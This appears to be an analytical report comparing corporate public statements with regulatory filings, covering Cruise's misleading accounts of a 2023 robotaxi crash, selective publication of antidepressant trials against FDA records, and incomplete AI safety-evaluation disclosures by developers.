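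At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car ran into her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her. Early news reports did not mention the other driver, and Cruise's executives became preoccupied with correcting them.

Shortly after midnight, Cruise's communications staff drafted a line for reporters: "The AV came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian." They did not yet know this was wrong. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted in a channel with 77 employees that the car had moved again, and more than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed. Senior leaders then decided to keep the original public statement. Staff continued to give reporters the "complete stop" line into the afternoon, along with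 a video that ended at impact.

The table shows what Cruise told each audience, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

| Date | Audience | What Cruise provided | Was the dragging included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October | Press | "Complete stop" line and a shortened video | No |
| 3 October, 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Spoken summary and a video that cut out | No |
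| 3 October, 11:30 a.m. | DMV | Spoken summary and a video | Not in the summary; disputed for the video |
| 3 October | City police, fire and transport agencies | Full video and a discussion | Yes, according to Cruise employees |
| 3 October, 1:40 p.m. | NHTSA | Full 45-second video | Yes |
| 3 October, 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA | Written report due within one day | No |
| 10 October | NHTSA | Written report due within ten days | No |
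| 24 October | Public | Blog post | Yes |
| 3 November | NHTSA | Written report due within 30 days | Yes |

The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most Cruise employees who discussed the meeting with Quinn Emanuel recalled playing the full version, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video over a connection too poor to show the ending.

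A written report might have settled the question, but Cruise was apparently not required to submit one to the DMV. Cruise believed the department's form for describing a collision applied only to cars with testing permits, and this car had a deployment permit. Cruise filed only an insurance form. A senior executive had also emailed the DMV's director a summary of the collision that morning, but it did not mention the dragging.

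The public first learned of the dragging on 6 October, when Forbes reported a local politician's claim that it had happened. Cruise said it had nothing to add when asked about the claim before the article came out. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars. Cruise described the dragging in its blog post the same day.

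### The false report to NHTSA

NHTSA's rules required Cruise to describe "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report and sent it to a deputy general counsel and the communications director for approval. According to notes from a meeting that morning, the deputy general counsel had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". Another lawyer had told a colleague that the video shown to NHTSA cut out before the car moved again. He suggested edits to the report, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. The edits included changing "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian".

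For the next report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news about the incident or the woman's condition. One answered "no", meaning only that he had heard nothing about her condition, so Cruise told NHTSA that there were no updates.

Some employees argued that the reports only had to describe the collision itself. The words "post-crash details" make that argument hard to defend. Cruise's best defence is that NHTSA had the full video an hour before the first report arrived. That suggests Cruise was not trying to keep the dragging secret from the agency for long, but the report was still incomplete.

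In January 2024, the law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence so far did not establish any intention to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The two accounts conflict, perhaps because prosecutors had evidence that the law firm lacked or because Cruise accepted the charge to avoid a trial.

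Cruise settled the charge through a *deferred prosecution agreement*, under which prosecutors can still pursue the case if the company breaks the terms within three years. Cruise had to pay a fine, set up a safety compliance program and report on it every year. The table lists the official penalties. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* gives the amount of the state settlement.

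| Authority | Penalty | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DMV, October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permit | Unreasonable risk to public safety; failure to disclose the car's second movement |
| Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | $112,500 settlement | Alleged incomplete information to the commission and misleading public comments |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million civil penalty | Incomplete reports under its standing order on crashes |
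| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine | False record intended to influence an investigation |

Only the Public Utilities Commission's case covered both what Cruise told a regulator and what it told the public. The federal penalties were only for its reports to regulators.

The three payments total about $2.1 million, or 0.007% of Cruise's $30 billion valuation in early 2021. Losing the permit harmed the company far more than the payments did. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled its fleet. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

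### Misleading publicity and *Shamoon v. General Motors*

GM investors sued GM, Cruise and several executives in December 2023. They claimed the companies had misled them for more than two years about how well the cars could drive themselves, and then about the collision. Smart Cities Dive reported that the SEC had also opened an investigation.

On 28 March 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar dismissed some of the investors' claims and let others proceed. Her opinion, published on FindLaw as *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, takes the investors' allegations as true, as courts must at this stage, so it does not establish that anyone committed fraud.

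The claims about the collision went ahead against Cruise and its former chief executive, Kyle Vogt. Neither disputed that the "complete stop" line was misleading, but both disputed that they had meant to deceive, that the statements were connected to trading in GM shares, and that the statements had cost investors money. On intent, Judge Kumar relied mainly on Quinn Emanuel's review, which reported that Vogt had learned of the dragging and had insisted on approving everything that went to the media.

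The claims about technology depended on the words each executive had used. "Level 4" comes from a published scale of driving automation. A Level 4 system must:

- do all of the driving itself, including steering and deciding how to manoeuvre, in the conditions it was designed for;
- bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when it cannot safely continue.

The investors alleged that remote workers took over the driving 2% to 4% of the time, and that cars often stalled in traffic until employees came to collect them. If either allegation is true, the "Level 4" description was probably false. Judge Kumar let these claims proceed against Cruise, Vogt and the former chief operating officer, Gil West.

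She dismissed the claims about the phrase "fully driverless". The companies had repeatedly explained that it meant the car had no safety driver, and Cruise had disclosed that it used remote workers, which California's regulations allowed for. The investors alleged that Cruise had 1.5 workers per car, who stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles, but even that did not contradict the companies' definition of "fully driverless".

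The investors also failed in their challenge to the claim that Cruise's cars were "safer than a human driver", because they offered no figures on human drivers for comparison. GM's executives had also called the cars "Level 4", but the investors did not show that those executives had seen the data contradicting the label. Vogt and West, by contrast, had allegedly received monthly reports on how often remote workers intervened.

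Pao and colleagues write that the court measured Cruise's public statements against the regulatory record and found gaps sufficient to support claims of both falsehood and intent. This goes further than the opinion. Judge Kumar measured "Level 4" against the industry scale, and Cruise did not contest that its statements about the collision were misleading. She used the regulatory record mostly for other purposes. Cruise had told some regulators about the dragging but not others, which made an innocent explanation less convincing. GM's share price had also fallen after the permit suspension and the recall, which helped the investors connect their losses to the alleged deception. Pao and colleagues also attribute to Cruise the argument that "Level 4" and "fully driverless" meant the same thing, but the investors made that argument.

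Cruise published an estimate with the recall that a similar collision could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The court's opinion converts this to between 82 and 820 collisions a day. That assumes 8.2 billion miles of driving a day, roughly the distance covered by all traffic in the United States, while Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in their entire history. The rate is the same, but a reader of the opinion could easily think that Cruise's own fleet was about to injure hundreds of people a day.

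In February 2026, Judge Kumar dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives. According to Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers, she accepted that she had been wrong to keep them in the case over statements they had not made. Cruise's executives had made those statements, which were about Cruise's readiness to run a revenue-generating robotaxi service without further research and development. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) gives the same reason for the dismissal.

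The case against Cruise and its former executives continues. At the end of May 2026, the investors asked the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected shareholders, the latest step recorded in Law360's *Shamoon,et al v. General Motors Company et al*.

### How a mandatory report became evidence

A rule that public statements must match filings would not have helped in the first weeks after the collision, because Cruise's press line and its first two reports to NHTSA left out the same fact. Cruise's communications director had to approve the first report. Cruise was exposed because it had to answer a specific question on a form, and the government had a video that showed what the answer left out.

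The filing helped the investors' case only indirectly. Regulators' objections led Cruise to commission the Quinn Emanuel review, and the published review gave the investors their best evidence of intent. Cruise and GM argued that the agreement with prosecutors had no bearing on the investors' case, according to Law360, and Judge Kumar's opinion does not mention the agreement.

This kind of accountability came after the woman had been injured and investors had bought GM shares at prices that may have reflected false claims. The threat of liability might make other companies more careful, but Cruise already faced that threat when its leaders chose to keep the misleading statement.

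Noticing a contradiction also depends on someone seeing the records and comparing them. In San Francisco several agencies saw the full video, and one of them told the DMV. Far fewer people can see the confidential summaries that AI developers file under state law, so a contradiction there could go unnoticed for years. Cruise could also have kept its lawyers' review private. By publishing it, Cruise earned credit with prosecutors but gave investors evidence, so another company might decide not to publish.

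### The incentive to speak vaguely

The technology rulings may also encourage companies to avoid precise words. The case against Cruise went ahead over its use of "Level 4" but not over "fully driverless". The law firm Cooley (2026) discusses the case under the heading "When Technical Jargon Cuts Against You". Pao and colleagues, partners at the same firm, draw on it in advising companies to use plain, non-technical language in public.

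The opinion only partly supports this advice. Dan Ammann, Vogt's predecessor as chief executive, had told investors in plain English that the cars ran with "the human out of the loop". Judge Kumar found that a reasonable investor could take this to mean that no human was involved at all, which would make it false. She dismissed the claim only because the investors had not shown that Ammann knew it was false. "Fully driverless" was legally safe largely because the companies had explained what they meant by it, so using a precise term and defining it could protect a company just as well.

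Saying less is easier, though. If an AI developer announces that a model is below the "High" threshold for cybersecurity in its published framework, a regulator or investor can check that claim against the framework and the test results. A general assurance about safety gives them almost nothing to check. The prospect of a lawsuit can therefore discourage a company from publishing a figure, whether true or false, unless another rule requires it.

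## Drug trials: regulators' files against published articles

In the Cruise case, lawyers compared what the company knew about a collision with what it told the public. Medical researchers have made the same kind of comparison for dozens of drug trials at a time. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its trials, but doctors mostly learn about them from journal articles. For antidepressants, the two sets of results were very different.

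### The comparison of 74 antidepressant trials

In a typical antidepressant trial, some patients take the drug, others take a placebo, and researchers compare how much each group improves. They could measure improvement with any of several questionnaires, use scores from an earlier or later week, and account for dropouts in different ways. The FDA therefore makes the company commit in advance to a plan that specifies the methods and the *primary outcome*, the comparison that will determine whether the trial succeeded. Afterwards, the company must report the result those methods produced and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check the analysis.

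Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of antidepressant trials with the journal articles about them. They covered 74 trials of 12 drugs approved between 1987 and 2004, with 12,564 patients. For the eight older drugs, they used paper copies of the reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

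Turner and colleagues started with the FDA's verdicts. The agency had judged 38 trials positive and 24 negative. In a positive trial, the drug beat the placebo on the primary outcome by a statistically significant margin. Turner and colleagues labelled the other 12 trials "questionable". In some of these, the drug did not significantly beat the placebo on the primary outcome but did well on several secondary ones. Others were "failed" trials, which could not give a clear answer, for example because even an established drug did no better than the placebo.

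Next, the researchers looked for an article on each trial. They searched databases and reference lists, contacted the manufacturer, and finally sent it a certified letter with a deadline for replying. They matched articles to trials by details such as the doses, the number of patients and the lead investigator. Few articles identified a primary outcome, so the researchers treated the first comparison between drug and placebo in the results as the article's main finding.

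| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Someone who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them apparently successful. That is a success rate of 94%, when the rate in the FDA's files was 51%. A reconciliation of the two rates would have two steps:

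- adding the 23 missing trials, only one of them positive, takes 48 of 51 to 49 of 74, or 66%;
- correcting the 11 articles that disagreed with the FDA takes 49 of 74 to 38 of 74, or 51%.

In this order, the missing trials account for about two thirds of the gap, but only about half if the 11 articles are corrected first. The size of each step depends on the order, as it did with the safeguards in the invented intrusion test.

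Whether an article presents a trial as positive is partly a matter of opinion, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. But nine of the 11 articles omitted the disappointing primary outcome, and the other two reported it less prominently than a better result. Counting those two as honest would lower the share of published trials presented as positive only to 90%. The count of unpublished trials may be slightly too high, because the researchers excluded articles that covered several trials.

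### How much better the drugs looked

Turner and colleagues also measured how far the articles exaggerated the benefit. They compared *effect sizes*. An effect size is the difference between the drug and placebo groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely patients' scores vary). The overall effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the articles, which is 32% higher. If the standard deviation on a depression questionnaire were 8 points, the drugs' average advantage over the placebo would be 2.5 points in the FDA's data and 3.3 in the articles. The articles reported a larger effect size for all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%.

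In the FDA's data, the effect size was 0.37 for published trials and 0.15 for unpublished ones. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore raised the overall effect size from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way the articles reported the published trials raised it further to 0.41.

Each of the 12 antidepressants still beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials, so the results don't mean that the drugs are useless. Companies may have decided not to write up disappointing trials, or journals may have turned the articles down. The files contain no record of either, so the results don't show who was responsible.

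### What made the comparison possible

A search of the journals alone would have found 51 trials and little sign of the other 23. The researchers could count the missing trials because a company must register a trial with the FDA before the result is known if it plans to use that trial to support an application.

The 11 misleading articles looked like ordinary reports of successful trials, so a complete list of trials would not have exposed them. To identify them, the researchers needed a primary outcome fixed in advance and access to the FDA's reviews, which showed how each trial had turned out. Neither the US state laws on frontier AI nor the EU's AI Act gives outsiders both of these for safety tests.

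Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, adds that the FDA's review process leaves companies less room to manipulate an analysis. The files are still a limited standard for comparison because, as Turner and colleagues point out, the method agreed with the FDA isn't necessarily the best one. Its advantage is that it was chosen before anyone saw the data.

Their sample also contained only approved drugs. When the FDA rejected a drug, outsiders often had to rely on the company's description of the decision. The agency has published its rejection letters since July 2025, and BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* cites an analyst who thinks companies can no longer easily misstate what the letters contain. Publishing the letters works much like a same-document rule, except that the regulator publishes its own text.

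### What the 2007 law requires

In September 2007, Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act (FDAAA), which put part of this record in public view. It applies to most trials of the drugs and medical devices that the FDA regulates, but not to phase 1 trials (the earliest tests in people) or small feasibility studies of devices. The company or institution responsible for a trial, its *sponsor*, must register it on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, at about the time the first patients join, and must name the primary and secondary outcomes in the entry. The site held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but most of them fall outside the law, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

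The sponsor must normally post results within a year of the trial's primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data for the primary outcome. Gottfried (2026), in *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors regarding unpublished clinical trial results*, lists what it has to include:

- how many patients entered the trial and how many finished it;
- the patients' characteristics at the start;
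- results for the primary and secondary outcomes, with the statistical tests;
- adverse events, meaning harm to patients during the trial.

The duty applies whether or not the FDA ever approves the product, as National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains.

Registering a trial in advance can expose a switched outcome. Suppose a sponsor registers a trial whose primary outcome is the average change in depression scores after eight weeks, and the drug does no better than the placebo. After six weeks, scores had fallen by half for 48% of patients on the drug, compared with 36% on the placebo. The sponsor publishes an article that opens with the six-week figures and omits the eight-week result. A reader who looks up the registry entry will see that the sponsor replaced the original outcome, and should find the eight-week result there too. The registry keeps earlier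 versions of each entry, so the sponsor can't change the outcome afterwards without leaving a record.

Switching outcomes matters because a sponsor that measures enough outcomes can usually find one that looks good. Under the usual statistical test, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of seeming to beat the placebo on any one outcome. If a trial measured ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Outcomes in a real trial tend to be correlated, which lowers the chance, but it would still be well above 2.5%.

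FDAAA requires sponsors to publish results in the registry, separately from any journal article, and prohibits them from knowingly submitting false or misleading information to it. It doesn't dictate how the article calculates its figures, or require the article to lead with the registered outcome or explain a departure from it. Readers therefore have to compare the two sets of results themselves.

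Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared registry entries with articles for large, late-stage trials published in high-impact journals between January 2016 and June 2017. In 74% of the trials, at least one result in the article differed from the registry, nearly ten years after the law passed. Because a single discrepancy was enough to count, this figure does not estimate how many articles would mislead a doctor.

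### Newer antidepressants

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA's files contained 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The agency judged 15 of them positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately.

Of the 15 trials that were not positive, seven (47%) were published in journals as not positive. The 2022 paper gives 11% for the older drugs (four of 37 trials). The 2008 paper counted three of 36, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

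Six of the other eight trials were never published. Five of those six tested vilazodone. The FDA's files included seven trials of the drug, and only the two positive ones were published in a journal.

The last two trials tested desvenlafaxine, and one article reported them together with a positive result. The planned analysis replaced each dropout's missing scores with their last recorded score. The article used a different method for dropouts and combined the two trials, which made the result statistically significant. Turner and colleagues found that combining the trials was not enough to produce a significant result with the original method. The article reported that each trial had failed on its own, but not until the fifth page of its results section.

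The articles also exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit less. The effect size was 0.29 in the articles and 0.24 in the FDA's data, a gap of 0.05 compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. The relative overstatement fell less sharply, from 32% to about 21%, because the newer drugs had weaker effects. The gap almost vanished when the researchers kept only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but those tend to be the doses that had worked best, so there were fewer unfavorable results to hide.

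Turner and colleagues list no public registry number for any of the six unpublished trials. All 22 trials with a number appeared in a journal in some form, including the two in the combined article. This fits the idea that registration makes a trial harder to suppress. But the same companies may have been careless about both registration and publication, or most of the unregistered trials may have been older.

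### Before and after the law

Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, tested the effect of FDAAA more directly. They took the 142 trials behind 37 psychiatric and neurological drugs approved between 2005 and 2014 and divided the trials by whether the law applied. It covered trials that started after 27 September 2007 or were still running on 26 December of that year.

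| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 101 | 41 |
| Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov | 64% | 100% |
| Results posted there | 10% | 100% |
| Trials the FDA did not judge positive | 29 | 6 |
| – with an accurate article | 12 | 5 |
| – with a misleading article | 7 | 1 |
| – with no article | 10 | 0 |

Among trials that weren't positive, the share with accurate articles rose from 41% to 83%, but the second figure is only five trials out of six. If the chance of an accurate article had still been 41%, five or more of the six would have had one about 5% of the time. One more misleading article would have reduced the result to four of six, and four or more would happen by chance about 20% of the time. The evidence that articles improved is therefore suggestive but thin, and much weaker than the evidence on registration and posting.

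*Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration, publication, and outcome reporting* (Phillips, Desai and colleagues, 2017) found a similar trend in 183 trials of heart and diabetes drugs. The share of published articles that agreed with the FDA's interpretation rose from 84% to 97%. However, the share of trials that the FDA judged positive also rose, from 76% to 91%. Sponsors have little reason to misreport a positive trial, so agreement would have improved somewhat even if they had treated negative trials as before.

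The law is not the only possible explanation for the improvement. In 2004, an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish only trials registered in advance. Registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005, as Turner and colleagues note in their 2022 paper. Antidepressant makers had also faced lawsuits and a series of critical studies, including the 2008 comparison. Turner and colleagues think the policy changes probably played a major role, but they accept that reporting might have improved substantially without those changes.

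The journals' policy could easily account for the rise in registration, because a sponsor that failed to register a trial risked losing the chance to publish it. The policy explains the jump in posted results from 10% to 100% much less well, because it concerned registration. FDAAA required sponsors to post results, so it probably caused most of that increase. The law, the journals, the lawsuits or all three together could have made the articles more honest.

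### Delay certificates and missing results

A sponsor can lawfully postpone posting its results by certifying, before the one-year deadline, that it is still developing the product for a first approval or will soon apply to add a new use to an approved product. It can then wait up to two more years, but if the FDA reaches a decision sooner, the results are due 30 days after that decision. If a trial of an unapproved drug ended on 1 March 2026, a sponsor that certified at the last moment could wait until about 1 March 2029. In the meantime, it could publish an article or a press release that readers could not check against posted results.

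There is a reasonable case for the delay when the drug is new, since rivals could otherwise use the results, and few patients can take an unapproved drug outside a trial. The case is weaker for a new use of an approved drug, because doctors can already prescribe it for that purpose and may have to decide without seeing the results.

Many sponsors that have no certificate still miss the deadline. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) excluded trials with a certificate and still found that compliance was "poor, and not improving", using registry data from March 2018 to September 2019. Of 4,209 trials with results due, 40.9% had posted them on time, according to The Publication Plan's *Less than half of US clinical trials report results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020). Including late results, the total was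 64%, according to InSight+'s *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished*.

The samples were very different, so this result does not necessarily contradict the 100% that Zou and colleagues found. Zou and colleagues looked only at company trials behind drugs that the FDA went on to approve. The FDA has just read such a company's files closely, and the company has a valuable product to protect. DeVito and colleagues included covered trials of products that never reached the market. A sample of approved drugs will therefore make a reporting law look more effective than it is.

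Journals sometimes have a fuller record than the registry. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) followed 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017. Journals had published results for 69% of them, but only 46% had results in the registry. FDAAA didn't cover all of these trials, so many of the omissions from the registry were legal.

The newest official figure comes from the FDA (2026), which announced in April that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. This figure may not be comparable with the 36% missing in the study by DeVito and colleagues. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) notes that the FDA did not disclose which period it had examined. The law's coverage had also changed, because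 a federal court ruling in February 2020 extended it to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

### Notices without fines

The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a year's delay. It first sends a warning called a pre-notice. If the sponsor doesn't fix the problem, the agency can issue a public notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to fix it before risking a fine.

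The FDA sent its first public notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. By July 2026, its page *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed eight companies, institutions and individual doctors, none of which had been fined. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* confirms that the agency had not collected any fines as of April. Turner and colleagues, citing a tracker run from Oxford, wrote in 2022 that the FDA could have imposed more than $5 billion in fines by then.

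The few notices seem to have had some effect. The first went to Acceleron Pharma over a trial of a cancer drug it had abandoned. The results had appeared in a paywalled journal in 2019, but according to TechTarget, the company added them to the public registry only after the FDA threatened a fine. Ocugen, which received a notice in 2022, also posted the missing results of a trial in which its dry-eye drug had failed on its primary outcomes.

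DeVito and colleagues think the lack of enforcement probably explains much of the poor compliance. The agency doesn't publish a running count of late sponsors either. The Oxford tracker, now the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, does, and it was still updating its data in November 2026. It can list sponsors whose results are overdue because the registry shows which trials exist and when they ended.

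On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It asked for voluntary compliance and kept formal notices in reserve. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* (2026), describes past enforcement as sporadic but thinks the reminders may mean the agency is becoming more willing to act. According to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting* (2026), the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, in October.

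## What AI developers publish about safety evaluations

Nobody has done a study of AI safety tests like Turner and colleagues' study of antidepressant trials, because outsiders have no list of the tests developers ran. Researchers have instead counted and graded what developers publish, and found large gaps. These surveys do not show how often a developer withheld a result because it looked bad. No published study appears to compare developers' reports from before and after January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect, so nobody knows whether the law has made the reports more complete.

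### Three surveys of disclosure

The largest count, by the technology research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, 31 of the models (3.6%) had a published safety result that the researchers could match to that model. Only nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 are in neither group, perhaps because their developers published something too vague to count as a result.

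According to Arab 48, the researchers searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive finding about harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). They did not count general statements that the company had tested the model. They also did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions, which can lower the rate considerably. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes results only for the largest, its disclosure rate is one in eight by this method, but one in one if model families are counted instead. SemiAnalysis itself warns against ranking the companies by their rates, because they divide and name their versions differently. It gives no comparable figure for US developers.

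Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a broader measure in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored the 16 companies, most of them American, that had signed the 2023 White House commitments on AI. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one it had met, according to its own public documents up to the end of 2024. Scores averaged 52% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

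Reporting safety evaluations was only one of the 30 indicators, so the 52% figure is not the share of companies that published their safety tests. Companies could lose points for work they had done but not described, although only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. They scored worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%, but a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences.

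*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training data to the effects of a model after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, which seems to show that companies have become more secretive. Some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed how much energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

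But the index had also changed its method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers added indicators and made several others harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, and gathered the information themselves for six companies instead of using reports from the companies. The 17-point drop therefore reflects both less disclosure and stricter scoring, and the averages alone don't show how much each contributed.

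Wan and colleagues found that most companies published some safety test results but gave limited detail about their methods. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. This overlap matters because a model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

### Unpublished results and hidden results

When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in late 2025, the system card did not mention any safety testing before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said the company had probably not done any, but that it might have run tests and not published the results.

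Chinese regulators may hold results that the public can't see. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* describes rules that require developers of generative AI services to undergo security evaluations and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before a public release. Some of the 813 models without a safety disclosure have probably been through this process. However, the rules focus heavily on political content, so a filing might contain nothing about whether the model can help with a cyberattack. In 2026, a state-affiliated research institute also invited companies to register for voluntary assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

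A company that publishes little may still publish unfavorable results. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* points out that DeepSeek's technical papers report that jailbreaks succeeded against its model up to three times as often as against comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a separate risk-control system solved the problem, but Lingua Sinica's own tests on the company's website cast doubt on that claim.

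A hypothetical pair of developers shows why a disclosure rate can't measure selective reporting. Each runs 100 safety tests and gets 40 bad results.

| Developer | Tests published | Bad results published | Bad results as a share of those published |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| B | 80 | 20 | 25% |

Developer A publishes very little, but its published results are representative. Developer B publishes 16 times as much but leaves out half of its bad results. A survey of disclosure rates would rank B far above A. To detect B's omissions, a researcher would need to know that B ran 100 tests and got 40 bad results. The FDA's files supplied this kind of information for antidepressants.

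A low rate is a problem even if nobody has hidden anything. Users of A's models can't learn much about a particular model from five results on others. Missing results matter most for open-weight models like DeepSeek's, because the developer cannot recall these models if someone discovers a dangerous ability after release.

### What system cards leave out

Even when developers publish a result, they often omit what a reader would need to interpret it. The STREAM standard for reports on chemical and biological tests has 28 criteria, according to McCaslin and colleagues. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report independently,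 and all three then settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

Google's report met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any one test, even counting criteria it met only partially. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The developers had different strengths, and about two thirds of the criteria were at least partially met by at least one of them. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the average report was probably worse.

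None of the three reports fully described how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or specified what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. The second omission makes selective interpretation easier, because a developer that has not committed to such a result in advance can decide that a score is reassuring after seeing it.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the other three. This comparison makes the results look more worrying, although on one test the experts answered a harder version than the model did.

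Readers also have trouble telling whether a report describes the model they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers and found that seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 uses general names such as "gpt-5-main", while the company's API offers dated versions, and the card doesn't show which of them OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version, but some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate risk, but the scores may not describe the product. One person did all the scoring for the study, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

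### Five recent cases

Google released an updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a reasoning mode, on 12 February 2026. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This account comes from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, which also filed the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

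When asked whether it had published new evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. It later said that it had run further tests, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch, but it did not point to any published results. Nothing suggests that those results were bad. A week after Deep Think's release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. That is plausible but unproven, since letting a model reason for longer can also raise its score.

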